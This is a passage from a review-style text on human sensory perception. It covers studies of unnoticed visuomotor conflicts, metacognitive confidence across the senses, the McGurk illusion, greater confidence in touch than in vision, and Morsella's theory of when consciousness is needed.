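*Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998) introduced a task that many later experiments have adapted. People used a stylus to draw lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the right hand and showed a line from a computer screen in its place. On normal trials, this line matched the person's own. On the others, the computer tilted it to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so people had to angle their own line the opposite way to make the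 visible one go straight ahead. For a line 20 cm long, a tilt of 10 degrees shifts the end sideways by about 3.5 cm.

People consistently made this correction. But when they said after each line which way they thought their hand had moved, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 also misjudged the direction. In a second session, they showed the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed, in case they had felt the movement accurately but struggled to describe it. Their answers were still poor.

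Fourneret and Jeannerod's suggestion that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate is too strong. Four people knew which way their hand had gone, and people who underestimate a deviation have still noticed some of it. Participants were also asked about their hand, not whether the line they saw differed from the one they felt. Seeing a straight line may have made the hand's path feel straighter, much as the lens made Rock and Victor's square feel narrow. If so, participants would have had little discrepancy left to notice.

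### What the hand is correcting

Someone steering a visible line towards a target can correct it by sight alone, moving left whenever it drifts right, without comparing what they see with what their hand feels. The correction therefore shows that the brain registered a visual error (the gap between where the line is and where it should be), but not that it produced a signal for the conflict between vision and proprioception.

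Some evidence suggests that the felt movement matters too. Kloss and Kunde (2026), in *Agents’ awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity*, cite a study of a patient who had lost all feeling from the body. Most people perform worse when the movement they see differs from the one they make, but this patient did not, apparently because there was no felt movement to interfere.

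Noticing a distortion also seems to depend on more than the visual error. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people steer a cursor with a joystick in a brain scanner. The computer bent the cursor's path on 79 per cent of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. People corrected the path and reached the target whether or not they reported a deviation.

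The researchers then calculated how many deviations people could have caught by judging only the cursor's greatest distance from a straight line. With the same rate of false alarms, they would have caught 42 per cent, but they actually caught 67 per cent. The extra information might have come from the felt movement, from the commands the brain sent to the hand, or from some other feature of the cursor's path, although the greatest distance explained people's answers better than the other visual measures the researchers tried.

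*Detection of mismatching visual kinematics* points to the same conclusion. In this experiment on delayed and displaced feedback, people detected some displacements better when they made the movement themselves than when they only watched. One reason people can correct for a conflict without noticing it may be that correcting and noticing use different information. Vision alone can guide a correction, but a person has to check the picture against something else to know whether it is accurate.

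### Damage to the frontal lobes

If correcting and noticing depend on partly separate processes, brain damage might impair one and spare the other. In *Preserved adjustment but impaired awareness in a sensory-motor conflict following prefrontal lesions*, Slachevsky and colleagues (2001) gave the line-drawing task to 15 patients with frontal lobe damage and 15 matched controls. Without telling the participants, they gradually tilted the line to the right, from 2 degrees up to 42. They measured correction by the area between the line a person drew and the line that would have cancelled the tilt exactly. They measured awareness by the tilt at which people first said that the line they were drawing was not the line they saw.

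Up to 24 degrees, the patients corrected about as well as the controls. At 24 degrees, 14 of the 15 controls were aware of a conflict, but only 3 of the patients were. Slachevsky and her co-authors conclude that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, is necessary for consciously monitoring an action but not for adjusting it to sensory feedback.

This is among the clearest evidence that good correction does not guarantee awareness. But patients had to volunteer that something was wrong, so some may have noticed the tilt without mentioning it. Beyond 24 degrees, the unaware patients' drawing became much more variable. Awareness may have helped the other patients cope with a large tilt, or more severe brain damage may have impaired both awareness and drawing.

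A follow-up study, *The prefrontal cortex and conscious monitoring of action* (Slachevsky, Pillon and colleagues, 2003), complicates this finding. It tested 20 patients and 18 controls with a constant tilt of 24 degrees, and this time a mask hid the line until the last third of its path. The researchers counted how many trials people needed before they could explain which way they had to deviate. Some patients worked this out as quickly as the controls and adapted their movements about as well. Others took longer or never worked it out, and both of these groups adapted very badly.

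Patients who could not explain the correction, or were slow to do so, also failed to make it properly, although patients in the earlier experiment had handled the same angle well. The mask is a likely reason. People could steer the line as they went along when they saw all of it, but with most of it hidden they had to set off in the right direction. The three groups also differed in how severely their brain damage affected planning and self-control in general, so knowing the strategy may not be what made the first group's movements better.

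### Walking, leaning and steering a joystick

The same split appears when people move the whole body. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, Kannape, Barré and colleagues (2014) had 14 people walk 1.8 metres towards a virtual target while a life-size figure on a screen copied their movements. On about three-quarters of trials, the figure veered off by 5, 10, 15 or 30 degrees after the first 30 cm, and people had to steer the opposite way to bring it back. They then reported whether the figure's movement had matched their own.

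People accepted the figure's movement as theirs on 96 per cent of trials with no deviation and 92 per cent of trials with a 5-degree deviation. Yet at 5 degrees they corrected their path by 3.3 degrees on average. The awareness threshold, the angle at which people accepted half of the movements as theirs, averaged 14.7 degrees.

In another block of trials, the same people counted backwards aloud in sevens as they walked. They took half a second longer to reach the target, but their corrections hardly changed, averaging 7.7 degrees with counting and 7.6 without. They did miss more of the 10- and 15-degree deviations. The threshold rose to 16.7 degrees, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

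Kannape and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic competed with awareness for limited mental resources. A simpler explanation also fits their results. People may have been more willing to answer "yes" while doing arithmetic. This would have changed few answers at 0 or 30 degrees, where nearly everyone was already sure, but many at 10 and 15 degrees, where people were undecided.

A second task had the opposite effect in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether awareness of a deviation depends on the body part that moves. They analysed data from 20 people, who steered a cursor to a target with a joystick in some blocks and by leaning with the whole body in others. The computer rotated the cursor's path by up to 30 degrees. For the second task, colour words printed in the wrong colour appeared inside the moving cursor, and people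 named the colour of the print.

| Movement | Threshold alone | Threshold while naming colours |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 26.8° | 22.9° |
| Leaning | 22.0° | 20.6° |

People noticed more deviations while naming colours, and they also steered more accurately. This may be because the words kept their eyes on the cursor, whereas counting backwards drew attention away from the walking figure. "Mental load" may therefore be too broad a description of what makes people miss a conflict.

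People who noticed only large deviations with one movement tended to notice only large ones with the other (a correlation of 0.71). Fasola and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain monitors movements largely in an abstract form, such as "move the cursor to the target", rather than separately for each body part. People with higher thresholds were also less sensitive to differences in angle, so the correlation is less likely to reflect only a habit of answering "yes".

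The direction of the deviation mattered as well as its size. People noticed fewer deviations when they had to correct by moving towards the middle, which was easier, than when they had to move further out. Similarly, people in the walking experiment accepted more false feedback in the conditions where they corrected more accurately. A more accurate correction leaves less visual error, so the distortion is harder to notice.

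Fasola and colleagues also describe a 1963 experiment by Nielsen in which people unknowingly watched the experimenter's hand instead of their own. When the experimenter drew a slanted line, the participants corrected for it. They noticed that the result was poor, but blamed their own lack of ability rather than questioning what they saw.

### Is the threshold sharp or graded?

In the walking experiment, people's answers changed more gradually than an awareness threshold of 14.7 degrees might suggest. Averaged over both blocks, they accepted 92 per cent of the figure's movements at 5 degrees, 74 per cent at 10, 47 per cent at 15 and 7 per cent at 30.

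A smooth average curve can hide sharp steps if each person switches at a different angle. But the curves Fasola and colleagues fitted to each person's answers were also shallow. For the joystick, their average slope corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 degrees, so someone with the average threshold would reject 16 per cent of movements at a deviation of about 14 degrees and 84 per cent at about 40 degrees. The largest deviation in the experiment was smaller than that, so the individual thresholds are rather uncertain.

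Even a shallow curve for one person doesn't prove that awareness comes in degrees. Suppose a person notices a deviation whenever the brain's measurement of it exceeds 15 degrees. As with the cut-off for seen and felt bars, sensory noise would make the measurement of the same deviation vary between trials, so the share of "yes" answers would rise gradually with the angle even if each moment of noticing was all-or-nothing. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish this from a faint impression that grows stronger with the angle.

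Graded answers could reveal partial awareness of a conflict. In *Is it me or not me?*, Naranjo and Schmidt (2012) used deviations of up to 27 degrees in one-degree steps and had people rate the conflict from 0 to 5. However, the researchers had first trained them to spread their ratings across the range of possible deviations, so intermediate ratings may partly reflect the training. Pereira's joystick experiment provides better evidence. People who reported no deviation were less confident in that answer when the cursor had strayed further. They seem to have had some access to the error even when they denied a deviation, so a "no" alone doesn't show that they were wholly unconscious of it.

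The threshold also varies so much between experiments that it can't be a fixed property of the brain:

| Experiment | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Detection of mismatching visual kinematics during visuomotor incongruence* | Tracing ellipses | People correctly identified displacements above 5.7° |
| Kannape and colleagues | Walking | Average threshold of 14.7° |
| Pereira and colleagues | Joystick | People caught 67 per cent of deviations averaging 20° |
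| Slachevsky and colleagues (2001) | Drawing lines | 14 of 15 controls were aware at 24° |
| Fasola and colleagues | Joystick | Average threshold of 26.8° |

Some of the variation must come from differences in method. Slachevsky's participants didn't know that anything would change and had to mention the change themselves, while in the other experiments the researchers asked about every movement.

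Experimenters can also shift the threshold. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* reports that people tolerated larger errors after practising with unreliable visual feedback, as causal inference would predict.

Salatino, Sarasso and colleagues (2023), in *Modulation of Motor Awareness*, lowered the threshold for awareness by applying magnetic pulses to the right premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. Their 14 participants became aware of a tilted line at 14.3 degrees without stimulation, 13.3 after sham stimulation and 11.1 after real stimulation. This type of stimulation usually dampens activity, so the researchers had thought it might make people less aware. The result suggests that the premotor cortex influences awareness of a deviation, but how it does so is unclear. The researchers didn't stimulate any other area for comparison.

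### Drawing circles with a hidden hand

The experiments so far show that people can correct for a conflict without noticing it, but they don't show whether noticing has any effect. Kloss and Kunde tested whether noticing the conflict changes how well people feel a touch on the moving hand.

They adapted a task from *Deceiving oneself about being in control* (Knoblich and Kircher, 2004), in which people drew while the speed of the visible movement changed relative to the speed of the hand. Participants often compensated for the change without noticing it. Larger changes were easier to detect, as were those that altered the shape of the drawing.

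In Kloss and Kunde's version, people drew circles on a tablet with a digital pen, one every two seconds, in time with a tone. A box and a cloak hid the right hand, and a white dot on a screen followed the pen. Each trial lasted six circles. In some trials the gain, which is the distance the dot moves for each centimetre of pen movement, stayed the same. In the others, the computer increased it by 20 to 72.5 per cent during the fourth circle. After a 50 per cent increase, people had to shrink the hand's circle to two-thirds of its size to keep the dot on the same path. They pressed a key with the left hand as soon as they noticed a change, and kept drawing.

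In half of the trials, a small device on the right hand vibrated during the sixth circle, at a strength set near the limit of what each person could feel. At the end of the trial, people said whether they had felt the vibration.

People drew smaller circles after the gain increased even when they didn't press the key. This was true at all four gain levels used to compare noticed and missed changes, from 35 to 57.5 per cent. When people noticed the change, they shrank their circles a little more. After an unnoticed change, they also started the next trial with smaller circles, although the gain was back to normal.

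To measure sensitivity to the vibration, Kloss and Kunde used *d′* ("d-prime"). Counting how often people felt the vibration would not be enough, since someone who always answers "yes" would never miss one. The measure therefore combines the hit rate $H$, the share of trials with a vibration on which the person says "yes", with the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of trials without one on which the person also says "yes":

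$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent and about −1.28 for 10 per cent, so someone with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent has a *d′* of about 1.28. Someone who says "yes" equally often with and without a vibration has a *d′* of 0.

| Average *d′* | Change noticed | Change missed | No change |
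|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (49 people) | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Second experiment (34 people) | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.21 |

In both experiments, people were reliably more sensitive to the vibrations when they had noticed the change than when they had missed it or when there was none. If the false-alarm rate were 10 per cent throughout, the sensitivity values in the first experiment would correspond to feeling 56 per cent of the vibrations when people noticed the change and 44 per cent when they missed it. People's readiness to say "yes" did not differ reliably between the conditions.

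In the first experiment, people could let the dot's circle grow, so they might have noticed a larger circle on the screen rather than a conflict with the hand. To address this, the second experiment required them to keep the dot between two rings, which forced them to compensate more. The effect of noticing was somewhat larger, as one would expect if people were responding to the conflict itself.

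Kloss and Kunde had also expected the brain to reduce sensitivity to touch when people missed a conflict, so that vision could guide the hand undisturbed, but they found only partial support for this. Sensitivity after a missed change was slightly lower than with no change in the first experiment and slightly higher in the second, and neither difference was reliable. In the rubber hand illusion, by contrast, the brain responded less to touch on the real hand, but people in those experiments kept still. Ernst and Banks had left open whether people discount one sense once they become aware of a conflict. If Kloss and Kunde's participants did, they evidently did not discount touch on the skin.

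### Did noticing make touch more sensitive?

The evidence for an effect of noticing is promising but not strong. Kloss and Kunde excluded 42 of the 91 people they recruited for the first experiment and 41 of the 75 they recruited for the second. Most of those excluded had felt fewer than 15 per cent or more than 85 per cent of the vibrations, which left too little variation to measure. This criterion is reasonable, but the results may not apply to people whose sense of touch is less stable during the task.

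The researchers planned for 66 usable participants in each experiment. When this proved unrealistic, they set an end date for recruitment. They show how the results developed over time as evidence that they did not stop when the results looked favorable. The smaller samples still make the size of the effect less certain.

An analysis of individual trials also gave less consistent results than the averages. In the first experiment, the odds of answering the vibration question correctly were 8 per cent higher after people noticed a change in gain, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). In the second, the odds were 20 per cent higher, which was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

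The size of the change might explain the difference in sensitivity, since people noticed large changes more often than small ones. Size and noticing were too closely linked to separate fully, but larger changes did not go with greater sensitivity among noticed changes or among missed ones. Speed might also explain the difference, because people who draw smaller circles in the same time move more slowly, and slow movement can make touch easier to feel. However, people also moved much more slowly after a missed change than with no change, and their sensitivity was about the same in both cases.

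A harder problem is that the researchers could not randomly assign who would notice the change. People might have paid more attention to the hand on some trials, which would have helped them both notice the change and feel the vibration. Kloss and Kunde checked for this by looking at consecutive trials. The time from a vibration to the gain change in the next trial was about as long as the time from a gain change to the vibration in the same trial. If sensitivity to the hand rose and fell slowly, people who had just felt a vibration should have been better at noticing the next change, but they were not better in either experiment.

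This makes the reverse explanation less likely, but the check is weak. Whether someone feels one very faint vibration depends largely on chance, so it is a poor measure of how closely they are attending to the hand. Attention could also have changed between trials, when people stopped drawing and answered a question. Only about a fifth of trials had no change in gain, which made it hard to estimate how well people could tell whether the gain had changed.

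The key press may also explain this pattern. People who had pressed the key no longer had to watch for a change and could give the vibration their full attention, while those who had missed the change, or had none to notice, were still watching for one. That difference in attention would produce the pattern even if awareness of the conflict had no effect on touch. Researchers could test this explanation by asking about the gain only at the end of each trial. They could also tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the change just after it happened, which would show whether knowing about a conflict is enough to make touch more sensitive.

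### The part played by intention

In all these tasks, people intend to make a particular movement. Salatino and colleagues describe a widely held theory that the brain uses its commands to the muscles to predict what the movement will look and feel like, then compares this prediction with what the person actually sees and feels. Someone who notices that "something is off" may therefore have detected a conflict between vision and proprioception, or between either of them and the intended movement. Arrighi's prism experiment has a similar ambiguity.

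Intention can strongly influence what people believe their hand is doing. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, tested 12 patients who were awake during brain surgery and rhythmically turning a handle. A current applied to the premotor cortex stopped the hand. Yet in eight of nine trials in which patients commented as they went along, they said they were performing the movement correctly. Another four patients, questioned just afterwards, said the same. Current applied to the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the hand also stopped the movement, but patients reported this every time. The numbers are small, but during premotor stimulation the patients seem to have reported the movement they meant to make.

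All of this arises differently when someone holds a square and looks at it through a lens. The deviated-feedback tasks mainly set vision against proprioception and the person's own plans, and the only touch Kloss and Kunde measured was a vibration unrelated to the conflict. These experiments also did not test whether midfrontal theta differs between noticed and missed deviations of the same size.

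In *Sensorimotor adaptation impedes perturbation detection in grasping*, Müller, Bendixen and Kopiske (2024) had people grasp real blocks in a mirror set-up that made each block look longer or shorter than it felt. In one condition, the mismatch appeared suddenly and then stayed the same, so people could adjust their grip until it fitted the felt block. In another, the mismatch kept changing, so they could never fully adapt. This design separated the size of the mismatch from the size of the grip error it caused.

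The title indicates that adapting to the mismatch made it harder to detect. A successful correction may remove some of the evidence that would have alerted the person. If a glass looks narrower than it is, someone who quickly learns how wide to open their fingers for it would then have less reason to notice that it looks wrong.

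## Judging which sense to trust

Someone who notices that a glass looks narrower than it feels knows that vision and touch disagree, but not which is wrong. To decide, they need some idea of how far to trust each sense. Judging this is a form of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own perceptions and decisions. Researchers usually measure metacognition by asking people how sure they are of an answer.

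### Three things a person can be sure of

*Metacognition in Multisensory Perception* (Deroy, Spence and Noppeney, 2016) distinguishes three things people could monitor when two senses contribute to a percept: how accurate the final percept is, how much each sense can be trusted on its own, and whether the two signals come from the same source. Each corresponds to a quantity in the causal inference model, although people may not have access to that quantity.

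Suppose a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, and a woman perceives it as about 57 mm. If someone asks whether it is taller than a 50 mm bar, she confidently says yes, and she is right whichever sense is accurate. If they ask how tall it would feel with her eyes closed, she might say 57 mm just as confidently and be wrong by 5 mm. If this happened with many bars, she would be good at monitoring her final percept but poor at monitoring what her hand contributed. She might still be able to tell whether she was looking at the bar she was holding.

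Deroy and her co-authors propose a similar experiment. People would report how large an object feels while they look at it, and then how large they think it would have felt if they had ignored what they saw. If the two answers differed, people might still have some access to touch alone. But they might also be guessing how vision had misled them, so it would help to compare the second answer with what they report when their eyes are closed.

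A conflict could also affect how sure people are without changing what they perceive. A flash and a beep from slightly different places might seem identical to a pair from the same place, yet leave people less certain that the two belong together.

Marc Ernst, who worked on the odd-one-out experiments by Hillis and colleagues, told Deroy and colleagues that people described the percept as "weird" when the conflict was large, although they seemed to combine the signals into something close to a single percept. This is an informal remark rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a person can sense that something is wrong with a percept before being able to say what.

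### Confidence in a fused syllable

The best evidence on these kinds of monitoring comes from speech. Meijer and Noppeney (2023), in *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion*, tested 14 people in three two-hour sessions. Participants watched a woman say syllables such as "ba", "da" and "ga", with white noise added to the sound. Her lips and voice matched in 576 clips per person, and in another 576 her lips said "g" or "k" while the sound was "b" or "p". After each clip, participants chose the consonant they had heard and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They then said whether the sound and the picture came from the same recording, and how sure they were.

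Participants also judged the sound and the picture separately. From the lips alone, they chose the right consonant about half the time (chance was one in six), but they were no more confident when right than when wrong. People can therefore be fairly accurate without knowing which of their answers to trust. Lips show where in the mouth a consonant is formed, but "b" and "p" look the same, and most errors were confusions of this kind.

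When the lips and voice in a clip conflicted, people usually heard a "d", "t", "g" or "k" instead of the real "b" or "p". This happened more often when they thought the lips and voice came from one recording, and more often still when they were sure of this. When they were more confident about the source, they were generally also more confident about the syllable. The causal inference model predicts these links because the same noisy signals affect both judgements, so the links don't show that people worked out the source first and then used it to decide how far to trust the syllable.

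To find out whether people had any sense of the hidden conflict, Meijer and Noppeney compared matching and conflicting clips that had led to the same answers. In both, people heard the same type of consonant and said that the lips and voice came from one recording. When people heard "b" or "p", or "d" or "t", they were less sure of both the syllable and the source if the clip contained a conflict. When they heard "g" or "k", neither kind of confidence differed reliably.

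Meijer and Noppeney conclude that, in the "g" and "k" cases, people monitored the final percept and had little or no access to the conflicting signals. But selecting trials by people's answers favours trials on which noise happened to hide the conflict. The experiment by Marly and colleagues has the same problem.

*Metacognition and Causal Inference in Audiovisual Speech* (Kimmet, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments with a total of 92 people, using clips without added noise. Participants chose a syllable and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In some clips the voice and face matched. Others usually produced a McGurk illusion, and others conflicted in a way people rarely fused, so they mostly heard the real sound. In the second and third experiments, the researchers compared only clips in which people had reported the same syllable.

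| Average confidence | Matching clips | McGurk clips | Rarely fused clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (30 people) | 89.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Second experiment (32 people) | 91.8 | 82.9 | not compared |
| Third experiment (30 people) | not compared | 87.6 | 88.6 |

The difference was statistically reliable only in the second experiment (p = 0.03), and not for any of the four syllables individually. This difference suggests that people can be less sure of an illusory syllable than of the same syllable when it is real. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident when they fused the lips and voice into one syllable and when they heard the voice correctly despite the lips. Their confidence in what they heard therefore revealed little about whether the lips and voice belonged together.

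People may have been less confident in the second experiment because they had two plausible answers to choose from, rather than because they sensed a conflict. The four possible answers to a McGurk clip included two blends that people might plausibly hear, whereas the answers to a matching clip included only one correct syllable. Kimmet and colleagues did not ask whether the lips and voice came from the same source, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

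Meijer and Noppeney suggest that the added noise may also explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, because it could have made conflicting clips harder to distinguish from matching ones. Both studies found that people can be very confident in a percept that combines conflicting signals, so a person who checks their senses only when they feel unsure would miss many such conflicts.

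### Does one system monitor all the senses?

To choose between touch and vision, a person has to compare how sure they are of each. This would be easier if the brain used a single scale for confidence, so that being 80 per cent sure meant the same for touch as for vision.

Some evidence points to a shared system. Faivre, Filevich and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral, modeling, and electrophysiological evidence for supramodality in human metacognition*, compared how well people monitored their answers in tasks using hearing, touch, vision, and hearing and vision together. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers, relative to how well the person does the task. People who were efficient in one task tended to be efficient in the others.

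People also seem able to compare confidence across senses. In *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition* (2016), participants indicated which of two decisions they were more confident in. They were about as good at this when one decision was visual and the other auditory as when both used the same sense. The brain may also check its decisions before anyone asks how sure the person is. In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025) recorded brain activity in 21 people during a visual task with no confidence ratings, followed by an auditory task. They found that an error signal common to both tasks predicted confidence.

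People who are good at monitoring one sense are not always good at monitoring another. In *Metacognition across sensory modalities* (2019), people judged visual contrast, warmth and pain. On average, their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well in all three tasks, but people whose confidence was a better guide in the vision task did not tend to have better-placed confidence in the pain task (a correlation of −0.01). The correlations involving warmth were inconclusive.

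These results could be consistent if the brain uses the same kind of calculation for each sense but calibrates it separately. *Modality independent or modality specific?* (2023) found that a single type of model best explained confidence in both vision and hearing, but with different settings for each. Two people could then use the same method to monitor their senses, while one trusts touch too much and the other trusts vision too much.

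### Why people reach out to check

People often touch things they have already seen clearly. They feel for the keys they have just watched themselves put in a bag, and museum guards have to stop visitors from touching statues. In *Spatial certainty*, Deroy and Fairhurst (2019) call touch the "fact-checking" sense and compare these habits with the biblical story of Thomas, who wanted to touch the risen Jesus because seeing him was not enough.

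Many of these checks are easy to justify. Touch gives information about weight that vision can't, and it is often better than vision for judging texture and material. People can't reliably tell glass from a clear plastic by sight, but they can by touch, because the two surfaces produce different friction against the finger. In studies from the 1980s by the psychologist John Flavell and colleagues, young children used touch to find out what objects were really made of. This suggests that checking by touch starts early, but not that children trust touch too much, since it is often the better guide to material.

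To show that people give touch special treatment, researchers have to test properties that people can judge just as well by sight, such as size and shape. They also have to separate these judgments from the judgment that an object exists. Samuel Johnson kicked a stone to refute the philosopher Berkeley's claim that material objects do not exist. Feeling a solid object's resistance may convince people that it is there without helping them judge its size more accurately than they could by eye.

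Deroy and Fairhurst argue that touch has an advantage because it makes people feel more certain, not because it is more accurate. Touch is also subject to illusions. On some phones, for example, a vibration makes a button seem to move when pressed, but the button feels fixed when the phone is off. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may go back to touch a tap even when they can see that it isn't dripping. Deroy and Fairhurst acknowledge that these cases are too varied to prove that people trust touch more than they should, so they turn to an experiment.

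### A length illusion for the eye and the hand

In *Confidence is higher in touch than in vision*, Fairhurst, Travers and colleagues (2018) tested 24 people with an upside-down T made of two raised plastic bars. The vertical bar in this figure looks and feels longer than it is. The horizontal bar was always 30 mm long, and the vertical bar ranged from 18 to 34 mm in 2 mm steps.

In one part of the experiment, people only looked at the figures. In the other, they closed their eyes and swiped an index finger once along each bar. They said whether the vertical bar was longer or shorter than the horizontal one, and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. Each person judged every figure eight times with each sense.

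| Measure | Vision | Touch |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical length that seemed equal to 30 mm | 24.6 mm | 23.1 mm |
| Sensitivity to changes in length (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 4.99 |

Vision was less affected by the illusion and much more sensitive to differences in length, and people were rightly more confident in it overall. But they were more confident in touch when the two bars seemed nearly equal, with the vertical bar between 2.6 mm shorter and 1.9 mm longer than the length that seemed to match the horizontal bar. When one bar clearly seemed longer, they were more confident in vision.

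Fairhurst and colleagues call this the "Doubting Thomas effect". One objection is that the greater precision of vision might itself lower confidence in ambiguous cases, because people can see clearly that the bars look equal. To test this, the researchers simulated an ideal observer with twice as much noise in touch as in vision. If $x$ is the apparent difference between the bars, measured from the point where they seem equal, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the observer's confidence that its answer is correct is

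$$\text{confidence}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|x|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. When the bars are at the point of equality, $x$ consists only of noise. Noisier touch produces larger values of $x$, but dividing by a larger $\sigma$ cancels this exactly, so the average confidence is 75 per cent for both senses. A difference in precision therefore could not produce the effect in an ideal observer.

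That answer assumes that people know how noisy each sense is. They may instead judge an apparent difference of, say, 4 mm by the same standard whether they see it or feel it. The sensitivities correspond to noise of roughly 1.5 mm for vision and nearly 5 mm for touch. When the bars seem equal on average, touch will often produce an apparent difference of 4 mm by chance, and people would be too confident in it. When the bars clearly differ, noise in touch will sometimes make a large difference feel small, whereas the difference will consistently look large. This would explain both halves of the result even if people had no special trust in touch.

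A study of sight and sound makes this explanation more plausible. In *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 99 people judge the direction of moving dots. In some displays, half the dots moved in the main direction but many others moved the opposite way. In others, only a quarter moved in the main direction, but few or none moved the opposite way. People were less accurate with the first kind of display, yet more confident. The researchers explain this with a model in which the first kind produces more variable evidence in the brain, but people judge the evidence from both kinds by the same standard.

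Researchers could test the explanation for touch by blurring the picture of the T until vision was noisier than touch. If people simply fail to allow for noise, they should then be more confident in vision when the bars seem equal, but if they particularly trust touch, they should still favour it.

Deroy and Fairhurst consider other explanations. People may trust touch because they feel more in control when they move a hand over an object than when they move their eyes. Touch also develops before vision and hearing, and it may be emotionally reassuring. Or being certain that an object exists may make people more certain of its size. A feeling of control should make people more confident in touch for every figure, so it does not explain why they were more confident only in ambiguous cases. Reassurance fits better, since people need it most when they are in doubt, but nobody measured it in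 the experiment.

### Is it rational to trust touch?

Reaching out to check can be sensible even if touch is less accurate than vision. With noise of 1.5 mm for vision and 4.8 mm for touch, combining the two would make an estimate only slightly more precise, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 mm at best. The greater benefit is that different things usually mislead touch and vision. A lens or a mirror distorts what people see but not the object in their hand, so touch can reveal an error that looking again would repeat.

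That benefit disappears when the same illusion affects both senses. A 27 mm vertical bar in the T usually looks longer than the 30 mm horizontal bar, and it usually feels longer too. Someone who checked what they saw by running a finger along the bars would get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

Believing touch over vision merely because it feels more certain is harder to justify. In the ambiguous cases, people gave higher confidence ratings to the less precise sense, so choosing by confidence would often mean choosing the worse one. However, participants used each sense in a separate part of the experiment, so they never felt a bar while seeing a different length and never had to choose between the senses. Even the claim that this bias leads people to reach out and check is therefore an extrapolation.

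Signals that inspire more confidence can also have more influence than signals people judge more accurately, even when people aren't deliberately choosing which to trust. Gao and colleagues had the same people judge which way a sound was moving while ignoring the dots. The dots influenced them anyway, and the kind that inspired more confidence had an estimated weight of 0.29, compared with 0.20 for the kind that people judged more accurately. This doesn't mean that people consulted their confidence before combining the signals, since the variable evidence could have affected both their confidence and the weight. Which kind of dots had more influence also depends on the method of analysis. The difference in *d′* between trials on which the dots and the sound agreed and trials on which they disagreed was slightly larger for the dots that people judged more accurately (0.80 against 0.61), perhaps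 because people more often saw which way those dots were moving.

If something similar happens with touch and vision, a person who stops to think may have no better information about which sense to trust than the automatic process used. A vivid but unreliable signal could bias the fused percept in its favour and then also seem more trustworthy than the other signal. To correct for this, the person would need other information, such as knowing that there is a lens in the way or that touch has been wrong about similar objects before.

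### Knowing better and feeling the same

Knowing which sense to believe does not always change what a person perceives. In an experiment reported in *Visual enhancing of tactile perception in the posterior parietal cortex* (Ro and colleagues, 2004), people saw what looked like a brush stroking their hidden hand. Nothing was touching the hand, and some of them knew this but still felt brushing.

They correctly believed that no brush was touching the hand, but they felt brushing anyway. They could have answered "not at all" if asked how sure they were that a brush was touching the hand, and "completely" if asked how sure they were that they felt brushing. A single confidence rating could therefore mean very different things, depending on whether people took it to be about the world or about their experience.

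This case also challenges the idea that people can settle a conflict by consulting what they feel. Nothing was brushing the skin, so the brushing people felt must have depended on what they saw or expected. Attending to the feeling in their hand would not have given them an independent check on vision. The same was true of Gibson's rod, which felt curved only because people were looking at it through a prism. Someone who doubted their eyes and touched the rod while still looking at it would have felt a curve too.

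People who say they feel a brush that they see on what looks like their hand may be vividly imagining the touch, or saying what they think the experimenter wants to hear, even if they know the brushing isn't real. Ro and colleagues did find that people became more sensitive to real touches for several minutes afterwards, so the experience affected more than their reports. Kloss and Kunde also found that people were more sensitive to touch after noticing a conflict. But feeling faint touches more easily is not the same as feeling a brush that isn't there, and it does not let a person know which sense is wrong.

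Beliefs can still affect percepts, because a person who suspects a conflict can act on the suspicion and so change the signals that reach the brain. Rock and Victor's shrunken square, for example, felt larger to most people once they closed their eyes. Deciding to trust their hand while they kept looking would not have made it feel larger. People may therefore have to look away before they can use touch to check vision.

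## Whether conflicts between the senses need consciousness

People can average conflicting sizes, correct a misleading movement and misperceive a shape, all without noticing that their senses disagree, so it is not obvious what noticing a conflict adds. In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), the psychologist Morsella argued that the brain does not need consciousness to combine the senses. According to Morsella's supramodular interaction theory, conscious states instead let competing urges influence a single action.

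### Morsella's argument

Morsella starts by asking why people are conscious of some things their nervous system does and never of others. People are never aware of controlling their pupils, but someone carrying a painfully hot dish to the table feels a strong urge to let go. Complexity can't explain the difference, because the pupil reflex is complex too. If someone covers one eye, the pupil of the other dilates, and the two pupils always match in size.

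Many theorists think that consciousness brings together information from separate parts of the brain. Morsella accepts this but points out that the brain also combines a good deal of information without it, so a theory has to specify which combinations need consciousness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When the senses conflict, as in ventriloquism, the brain resolves the conflict without the person being aware of it.
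2. When urges to act conflict, as when someone carries a painfully hot dish, the person feels the conflict.
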